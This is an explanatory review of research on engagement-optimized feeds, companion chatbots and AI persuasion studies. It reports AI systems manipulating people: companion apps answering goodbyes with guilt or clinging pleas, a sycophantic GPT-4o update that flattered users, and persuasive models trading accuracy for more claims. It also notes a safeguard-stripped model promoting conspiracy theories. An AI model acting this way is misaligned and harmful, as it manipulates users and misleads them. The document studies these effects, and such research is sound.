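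Meta's internal plans were also fairly modest. In a 2026 trial in Los Angeles over social media addiction, the plaintiff's lawyer showed the jury a 2022 document with "milestones" for Instagram. In it, Meta projected that average daily use would rise from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026, according to the legal newspaper Daily Journal and the local broadcaster KQ2. That is an increase of 15 percent in three years, or slightly less than 5 percent a year. These figures are projections, so they don't show actual use.

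In another document from the trial, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, wrote that his "stretch goal" was to get on track to pass TikTok in time spent. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified that time spent was a proxy for how Instagram was doing against competitors, and that Meta now focuses on "utility and value".

Competition between apps can explain why every company measures gains while the total time people spend on the apps barely rises. Suppose two apps each get 60 minutes a day from the same person. Each improves its recommender and gains a minute in its own test, but 48 seconds of that minute come from the other app. Once both have improved, each has gained only 12 seconds, and the person's total has risen by 24 seconds. Neither company would see this in its test, because the test compares two groups of the company's own users and doesn't measure where the extra time came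 from.

In experiments, people who used one platform less sometimes switched to rivals and sometimes spent less time on social media overall. Some Instagram users in the chronological-feed experiment spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so some of the time Instagram gains from better ranking probably comes from those apps. But in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks, and these people also used other social media less, watched more television and saw more of their friends and family. People may switch to a rival when a feed becomes less appealing, but leaving an app entirely seems to break a wider habit of using social media.

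### Habit and self-control

Time spent also overstates how much people want to watch. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) studied about 2,000 Americans' use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. For 20 days, they paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of these apps. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, it was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the comparison group, which suggests using the apps is partly a habit.

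The researchers also let some participants set daily limits on their own future use. This reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or about 16 percent, even though nobody was paid to set limits. People already spending exactly as much time as they wanted would have had no reason to set them. The team fitted an economic model to these results and estimates that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use.

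That figure depends on the model's assumptions, and TikTok was not among the apps studied. The figure also doesn't measure how much of the self-control problem comes from better recommenders, because people can also struggle to stop scrolling through an unranked feed of friends' photos. But it suggests that watch time is a poor proxy for what viewers want, since a recommender trained on watch time counts minutes that viewers regret the same as minutes they're glad they spent.

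Habit also makes the company tests harder to interpret. About a third of the reduction in use persisted after the payments ended. If increases persist in the same way, a better feed could gradually strengthen the habit, and a one-week test would underestimate the feed's long-term effect. The test would overestimate that effect if part of the gain came from novelty.

### Feeds of AI-generated video

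AI-generated video could in principle remove one limit on feeds, since no one would have to film the ideal clip for a particular viewer. OpenAI and Meta both launched feeds of AI-generated clips in September 2025. OpenAI's Sora app passed a million downloads in less than five days, but in March 2026 the company announced that it was closing the app. Generating video takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI could use for other products, so the closure alone doesn't prove that viewers had lost interest.

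In October 2025, Meta's management told investors that retention on its Vibes feed looked good and that use was growing week by week, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as 'Superintelligence' Drive Accelerates*. Image and video creation in the Meta AI app had risen more than tenfold since the launch. But that figure measures how much people make, and they may enjoy making clips more than watching other people's.

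Neither feed was a good test of how much attention optimized video can capture, because people wrote the prompts and a recommender chose among the results. The apps worked much like an ordinary feed with a new source of clips. A stronger test would be to train a video generator directly on viewers' reactions, as Meta did with ad text, and compare how long people watch its clips with how long they watch the best human-made ones.

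### Courts and regulators

Lawsuits can also limit engagement. In a Los Angeles trial, a 20-year-old woman said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury found Meta and Google liable for harm and awarded her $6 million in total, and another trial was under way in Oakland in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026). That month, Meta also agreed to an $18 billion settlement with 48 US states over teenagers' mental health. According to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026), the company promised to take steps to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram and to put teenagers in age-appropriate accounts.

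The European Union is challenging the feed's design more directly through its Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken this law through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalized recommender. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) argues that constantly "rewarding" users with new content fuels the urge to keep scrolling. Critics make a similar argument about slot machines' unpredictable payouts. The Commission also says that TikTok's screen-time tools are too easy to dismiss. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

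The Commission issued a second preliminary finding against TikTok in July, on the protection of minors, and a third on 6 November, on "rabbit holes", which are long runs of similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos and chose ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules because they wanted to study the effect of repetition. They found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026). *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that TikTok told the Associated Press the findings were "fundamentally inaccurate".

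None of the three findings is final. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine TikTok up to 6 percent of its global annual revenue. It wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want to see instead of how long they watch, which is the main proxy behind the feed. In September, the Commission also proposed a KIDS Act, which would ban platforms from recommending content to children based only on engagement signals.

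## Companion chatbots

A chatbot writes each reply for one person, whereas a video feed chooses among existing clips. The chatbot's maker can therefore tune its manner as well as its content, making it warmer, more flattering or harder to leave. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI sell conversation with an artificial friend, partner or fictional character, and many people also turn to general assistants such as ChatGPT for company.

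Chai Research, which runs one of these apps, reported large early gains from optimizing for engagement. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a reward model on signals from users' conversations. They used it as a proxy for engagement in a best-of-n search, rejecting low-scoring replies before users saw them. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70 percent longer, and retention rose by more than 30 percent. These gains are much larger than the fraction of a percent that a good update adds to a mature video feed, but Chai's chatbot ran on a language model with only six billion parameters, so it had a lot of room to improve.

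### Setting the dose of warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. A strongly relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, confides in the user, and claims to have feelings and experiences of its own.

The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model, and a technique called a steering vector. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns the conversation into long lists of numbers. From about 16,000 pairs of replies, one warm and one distant, the team trained a single further list, v. Adding v at one of the middle layers makes warm replies more probable, and subtracting it makes distant ones more probable. During a conversation, the model works with

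$$h' = h + \lambda v,$$

where h is the layer's normal output and λ is the dose. At 0 the model behaves as usual. In the trials, the warmest version had a dose of +1 and the coldest −1.

Instructing the model to be friendly would have been easier than steering it, but users can undo an instruction by asking for a different tone. In simulations of such requests, models with only written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

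The main trial recruited 2,028 British adults, a third of whom had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Each talked to one of five versions of the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, with about 400 people per version. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or British policy, and gave half of them a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey roughly a month later.

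People found the chatbot most engaging at a dose of +0.5 and less so at +1. Their attachment to it and their interest in future AI companionship also peaked at +0.5. An earlier test with 297 people had found the warmer versions about as coherent as the others, so garbled replies don't explain the decline. Kirk and colleagues suggest that extreme displays of emotion put people off because people don't expect them from a machine. With only five doses tested, the true peak could lie anywhere between 0 and +1.

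Commercial chatbots may already be close to that peak. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking increased every year. The median 2025 model matched a dose of 0.28. If the trend continues, further increases could soon make chatbots less appealing. However, the curve is an average over people who may each prefer a different dose. Adjusting the dose to each user might work better than any single setting, but the trial didn't test this.

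It did test memory, which many companies sell as an improvement. People clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered them, but they didn't find it any more engaging, likeable or helpful.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can crave something they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues looked for signs of a similar split between liking and wanting.

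After the first session, people rated the warm versions (those with a positive dose) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the change came from people finding the cold versions more engaging over time. A company that compared the two in a single conversation would find an advantage for warmth almost three times as large as the one that remains after a month.

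Wanting, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that their conversations had finished. Sadness averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. It rose by about 2 points a week overall, and slightly faster with warmer versions. After a month, people who had talked to warm versions were also about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship. Yet they increasingly felt that the chatbot didn't understand them.

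At the end, the researchers announced that they were shutting down the servers. People could leave at once or stay, without extra pay, to say goodbye to their chatbot. About 44 percent stayed. The odds of staying were twice as high as among people who had had only one session, which implies that roughly 28 percent of that group stayed.

This evidence for growing desire is weaker than the evidence for fading enjoyment. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. The study also paid them to attend scheduled sessions, so it can't show whether anyone would have chosen to spend more time with a warm version.

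For 23 percent of participants, sadness at stopping rose while enjoyment fell. Kirk and colleagues treat this pattern as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that talking to a warm version instead of a cold one raises the share of people who show it by about 4 percentage points, or one additional person in every 23. For warm versions discussing emotional topics, compared with cold ones discussing policy, the increase is 9 points, or one in 11. But the classification is based only on whether each person's feelings trended up or down, so it can include people whose feelings barely changed. After a month, the warm versions had made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health.

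### Replies to a goodbye

Companion apps can also pressure users to stay when they say goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had a language model pose as a user of six apps, chat briefly and say goodbye, 200 times per app. Five of the apps responded to an average of 37 percent of the goodbyes with guilt, intrigue or other pressure, with rates from 13.5 percent at Chai to 59 percent at PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did. The audit can't show whether companies designed these replies or the models learned them from fiction and role-play.

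To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either an ordinary goodbye or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Chatbot's reply to the farewell | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
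|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that the user didn't answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The paper's headline figure, a boost in engagement of up to 14 times, is based on the number of messages sent, and people who got an ordinary goodbye sent almost none. The most effective reply added 82 seconds to a 15-minute conversation, or about 9 percent. It worked equally well after a five-minute conversation, so it doesn't seem to require much of a bond with the chatbot.

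Curiosity helped explain why the promise of "one more thing" kept people in the conversation, but enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. All five replies also provoked anger, which led people to write more but not to stay longer. In three quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the user repeated that they wanted to leave. When the chatbot had described grabbing the user's arm, about a third of the users' responses were hostile or uncomfortable.

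The needy plea gained the least time and raised people's intention to quit by 24 points, so an app that used it often would probably lose users. The curiosity hook did not raise that intention in the experiment, but people judged it after seeing it only once. Someone who is told every evening that there is one more thing to hear will probably stop being curious. In a summary for a talk, De Freitas (2026) adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people chatting if they sense an intent to manipulate them.

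### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

OpenAI had trained the model with several reward signals, which score its replies so that training makes high-scoring ones more likely. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

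OpenAI first tried the update on a small share of users. Employees told The New York Times that these users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily, according to a passage quoted in the blog post *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company trusted the user data and completed the release on 25 April. Three days later, it began restoring the previous version.

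This episode doesn't show that flattery reduces engagement, though people often take it as proof that flattery backfires. OpenAI's tests had found that people used the updated model more often, and a few days were too short to learn whether they would tire of the flattery. The company withdrew the update because it judged the behaviour unacceptable. Kirk's results suggest that some of the appeal would have faded. The study's steering vector also affected flattery, raising the model's score on sycophancy tests from 37 percent at a dose of −1.5 to 89 percent at +1.5.

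A flattering chatbot might also keep people using it by making the alternatives less attractive. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 people, including one in which participants discussed personal problems with an AI every other day for three weeks. If friends seem like harder work after that, people can end up spending more time with a chatbot even if it becomes no more enjoyable.

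After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it still had commercial reasons to make ChatGPT warm. Users of GPT-5 missed the friendliness of its predecessor, GPT-4o, and OpenAI brought back a warmer tone in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. That month, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and the company aimed for 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year.

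### Heavy use and loneliness

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the first long trials of emotional reliance on a chatbot. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, 5.6 with the neutral one and 4.4 with text, so making the voice more expressive added about 36 seconds a day.

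People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it, and less social at the end of the month, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels on these measures. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone who is becoming lonelier may talk to a chatbot more. The first version of the paper also reported differences between voice and text, but a revised analysis found no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

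In a later trial, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Relative to the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.1 standard deviations and saw more people in person. The effect on loneliness is small, and participants knew which group they were in. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, but by then 34 percent of the one-day group and 24 percent of the two-week group had stopped answering surveys.

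The heaviest users did not benefit most from stopping, as they should have if time with a chatbot directly caused loneliness. People with older accounts did benefit more, however. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, and some said that without it they asked friends or colleagues for help. An assistant may therefore reduce human contact even if nobody has tuned it to be good company.

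Companion users also tend to keep their habits. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. A quarter of the 439 had quit. The people who had used the app most intensively at the start were more likely to have stayed, and they later used chatbots more for companionship. Continued heavy use was associated with slightly lower wellbeing, mostly among people who spent less time with others in person. The survey doesn't show whether the app caused the lower wellbeing, and the follow-up may have missed many people who had lost interest.

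As a source of comfort, companion chatbots don't yet look like a supernormal stimulus. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an experiment in which talking to a chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another, texting a chatbot daily helped less than texting a randomly assigned person daily, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. A chatbot's main advantage may be that it's always available.

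### The users who respond most

As with slot machines, a few people can respond far more strongly than the average indicates. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper to the MIT trial, found that a small number of participants used ChatGPT far beyond the required time, and that they were more likely to report lower emotional wellbeing than at the start.

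OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of users show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week and that 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. That is 150,000 and 70,000 people for every 100 million weekly users. The company can't tell how many of them would have had the same problems without a chatbot.

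A company that looks only at averages could easily miss harm to such a small group, or even count it as success. Suppose an update leads the most attached 0.15 percent of users to double their time with the chatbot and affects nobody else. If those users started at the average, total use would rise by 0.15 percent, and the update would look like an ordinary, modest success.

OpenAI researchers who worked on the MIT trial suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company did nothing with the idea for months, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. It acted after reports of severe effects on some users. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* reported that retraining with advice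 from more than 170 mental health experts had cut undesirable responses by 65 to 80 percent.

Harm to a few users can also bring a company legal trouble, however much attention its product attracts. Fang and colleagues cite estimates that Character.AI handled 20,000 queries a second and that people spent about four times as long with companion chatbots as with ChatGPT. De Freitas and colleagues list Character.AI among the companion companies involved in legal disputes, and Kirk and colleagues note that lawsuits over the deaths of young users have helped force urgent changes to chatbots' safeguards.

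## Persuasive conversations with language models in experiments

Companion apps use conversation to hold people's attention, but chatbots can also be used to try to change what people think. Between 2024 and 2026, Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford and various colleagues ran three large studies of how much optimization helps chatbots persuade people. They varied the models' size, training, instructions and speed, and set the models against some of the world's best debaters.

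All three measured persuasion in much the same way, by asking people to rate their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100.

### Larger models and single messages

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested arguments of about 200 words, written by 24 language models, on ten American policy issues, such as abolishing the electoral college. The smallest model had 70 million parameters. The team assumed 300 billion for the two largest, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose sizes are unpublished. The 25,982 American adults in the experiment each read one AI message, one human-written message or nothing, and then gave their opinion.

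A message from a model of average size shifted opinion by 5.8 points. In a linear fit against the logarithm of model size, each tenfold increase in parameters added 2.9 points. Yet Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than a model with seven billion parameters, and no model's messages were significantly more persuasive than the human-written ones.

The study's preprint, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), described a logarithmic curve. For the published version, the team also tried other curves, and one that levels off fitted best. Going from 300 billion to 30 trillion parameters would add 5.8 points on the logarithmic curve but only 1.25 on the one that levels off. However, the two curves were almost equally accurate when the researchers left out one model at a time and predicted its result from the others, with an average error of 1.47 for the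 logarithmic curve and 1.40 for the other.

Part of the early gain came from models learning to do the task at all. The researchers checked whether each message was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the right side. Small models often failed, while the largest had perfect scores. After adjusting for these scores, they found no significant link between size and persuasiveness. They estimate a ceiling of about 12 points for this kind of message, but nobody had trained these models to persuade, and a model trained to do so might exceed it.

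After allowing for model size, individual messages varied more than models did, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points between messages and 1.0 between models. By the best-of-n arithmetic, a campaign that could identify the best of ten messages would gain about 5 points, four times the 1.25 points that the better-fitting curve predicts for a model a hundred times larger. The gain would be smaller for a good model, because some of the variation comes from the small models' failures. Identifying the best message is also difficult, and the team tried to automate it in their next study.

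### What improves a conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues moved from studying messages to studying live conversations in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). Across three experiments with 76,977 British participants, 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 percent. So single messages had not reached the limit of how far people could be persuaded. The effect of a conversation averaged 9.4 points, and the table shows how much other changes added to it.

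| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.59 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Picking replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.32 |
| Picking replies with a reward model (commercial models) | 0.63 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
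| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

The persuasive effect rose linearly with the logarithm of computing power. A flexible curve predicted the results no better than a straight line, so there was no sign of levelling off. But the best current models had an effect of about 10.6 points, and doubling that through computing power alone would take nearly five million times as much. Among the commercial models, the link with computing power was too weak to detect.

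Post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after initial training on text, made a larger difference. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. Based on the trend between computing power and persuasiveness, a gain that large would require about 160 times as much computing power. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed, or whether it meant to make the model more persuasive.

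### Picking the most persuasive reply

The researchers' own post-training used a reward model. They had 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone, and they knew how far each person's opinion had moved. They trained another copy of GPT-4o to predict this movement from the conversation up to any given point. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the person saw only the one the reward model scored highest, much as in Chai's search for engaging replies.

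With this method, a model of eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts resemble one another, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. All the drafts at a given turn followed the same instructions, so searching across several strategies would add variety and could improve the search.

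Giving the models personal information made them only slightly more persuasive. The information included people's initial opinions, their reasons and nine facts such as age and party. The team tried adding it to the instructions, the training data and the reward model, but the gain never exceeded one point. Smaller studies had found similar results. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that GPT-4's tailored messages were no more persuasive than its generic ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for either tailoring or interaction, though the much larger *Science* study did find an advantage for interaction.

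If everyone had a particular message that would work on them, as the warning Altman recalled implies, knowing more about a person should have helped more than it did. But even without the extra information, the chatbot could adapt to whatever the person typed. The researchers also didn't give it years of someone's private messages or let it try thousands of approaches on the same person.

The team also estimated the effect of the most persuasive combination of model, instructions, post-training and personal information. They used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasive effect, without using the outcomes of those conversations to make the predictions. These conversations had an average effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. No one has yet tested the combination in a new experiment.

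### Counting claims

Telling the model to use facts worked better than seven alternative instructions. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. This led the researchers to examine claim density, the number of fact-checkable statements a persuader makes in one conversation. GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts closely matched those of professional fact-checkers.

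Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Claim density explained 44 percent of the explainable variation in persuasion among all versions tested, and 75 percent among commercial models.

Additional claims explain only part of the reward model's effect. It made the open models 2.32 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims account for about 0.35 points, so the reward model must also have selected replies that were more persuasive for other reasons.

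### Champion debaters

If people respond to the number of claims, AI should have a large advantage over human persuaders, because it writes much faster. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in 18,978 text conversations, most of them about ten British policy questions. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

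| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still beat them by 4.6 points, or by 6.0 in an analysis that estimated the AI's effect separately for each experiment.

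Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see what it would have written at any point, and see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person. Afterwards they made about 54 percent more claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which was not statistically significant.

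The researchers also tested a version of the AI limited to roughly a debater's reply length and speed. It wrote about 55 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the normal version wrote 294 words and answered in under a second. The constrained version was as persuasive as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points, and 4.2 points less persuasive than the normal version.

People who talked to the constrained AI thought its arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less. Their ratings of how well it understood them also fell, but only about half as much. This fits the claim-density account, but the constraint changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

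*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) seems to conflict with the debaters' defeat. It combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in how persuasive AI and humans were. However, its search ended in May 2025, and many of the models were much older, including GPT-3. Seven of the 12 comparisons also used single messages, in which an AI gains nothing from writing quickly.

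### Would more claims keep working?

When the researchers constrained the AI, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it lost 4.2 points. As an illustration, suppose that the whole loss came from the missing claims and that persuasion grows with the logarithm of their number. The gain for each doubling is then

$$\frac{4.2}{\log_2(37/12)} \approx 2.6 \text{ points}.$$

Gaining another 4.2 points above the normal AI would take the same proportional increase again, from 37 claims to about 114.

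A reader might not absorb 114 claims in one conversation. The normal AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation and made one claim every 52 words. At that rate, 114 claims would take about 5,900 words. Someone who reads 240 words a minute would need 25 minutes just to read them, without typing any replies, while the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI could use fewer words per claim, but Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a rapid stream of claims could leave people "drowning in information".

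The curve is also uncertain. The coached debaters made only about five claims per conversation, yet they tied with the constrained AI, which made 12. A logarithmic curve through the coached debaters and the normal AI rises about 1.4 points per doubling of claims instead of 2.6. On that curve, another 4.2 points would take roughly 300 claims.

No one knows why the number of claims matters. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might make the case look strong. More claims might also raise the chance that one of them convinces a particular person. In that case the effect would depend on the best of n claims, and it could grow even more slowly than the logarithm of n.

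Two other experiments suggest that quality or relevance can make up for quantity. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, had an AI argue against conspiracy theories that people believed, and removed possible causes of its success one at a time. The effect was greatly weakened when they told the AI to argue without facts or reasoning, but not when they halved the length of its replies or replaced the conversation with a single message that answered the person's own reasons. But only 137 people got the short replies, and the researchers had chosen group sizes to detect a halving of the effect, so they could easily have missed a loss of two or three points.

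In the other experiment, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) used a newer model, which made about eight claims per conversation and still shifted opinions by 12.6 points. The comparison is loose because they deliberately chose issues on which people had been easy to persuade, and they measured opinions before and after the conversation without a control group that skipped the persuasion.

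### How little persuaders differed

Individual talent made little difference in the debater study. Among persuaders of the same kind, the standard deviation of their effects was about 0.7 points. The highest individual estimate, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, four points below the AI's.

With so little variation, there is almost nothing to gain from searching for exceptional people. If talent follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the best of 1,000 similar persuaders would be only about 2.3 points above their average. The tournament started with 1,154 members of the public, and roughly the top tenth went on to compete with the AI. This top group was 2.5 points more persuasive than random members of the public. Even perfect selection of the top tenth should add only about 1.2 points, so practice and larger prizes may explain the rest.

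Style didn't help much either. In 71 percent of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

The small differences may be specific to typed conversations between strangers, where everyone works under the same limits. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting, so human persuaders couldn't use prepared answers. A good salesperson might do much better face to face, and a friend might do better with someone who already trusts them. The results are therefore weak evidence about Linch's examples of great persuaders, Bill Clinton and Zhou Enlai.

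### Months later

Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and found that most of the effect had faded. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

In the *Science* study, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The later survey found about a seventh of the effect left after ten months. A steady loss of about 60 percent a month would have left almost nothing by then, so the loss probably slows, although the two studies used different models.

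The part of the effect that remains after months is evidence that people weren't just giving the researchers the answers they seemed to want. Because the rest fades, a campaign would probably have to talk to people close to a vote, or talk to them repeatedly. The researchers don't know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether people become harder to persuade each time.

### Real money

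Because people can change a rating without giving anything up, the team also tested whether AI could persuade them to donate money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some talked to Claude Opus 4.6 and others to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. A control group had a conversation unrelated to persuasion.

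The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more. When the researchers offered people another £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either.

People may give up a £1 bonus much more easily than they commit to a monthly donation from their own bank account. The AI also had different instructions in this experiment, which were to explain what a donation would achieve. The paper cites earlier work in which AI's effects on opinions and on behaviour were uncorrelated, and in which conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. Increasing claim density may therefore work well for changing ratings but poorly for changing behaviour.

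### The cost in accuracy

In the *Science* study, the fact-checking model rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate. But changes that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. When instructed to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate 62 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combination, 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the average.

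The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent evidence, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. In the debater study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people could hardly tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's feeling that the persuader had lied. A company that trains a model only to persuade would therefore see no drop in persuasiveness as accuracy declined.

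A stricter test is whether AI can persuade people of things that are false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary version gave similar results.

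So on average the truth was no more persuasive than falsehood, although fact-checks rated 91 percent of the theories as false. A second conversation, which corrected the chatbot's false claims, left people about six points less convinced of the theories than they had been at the start.

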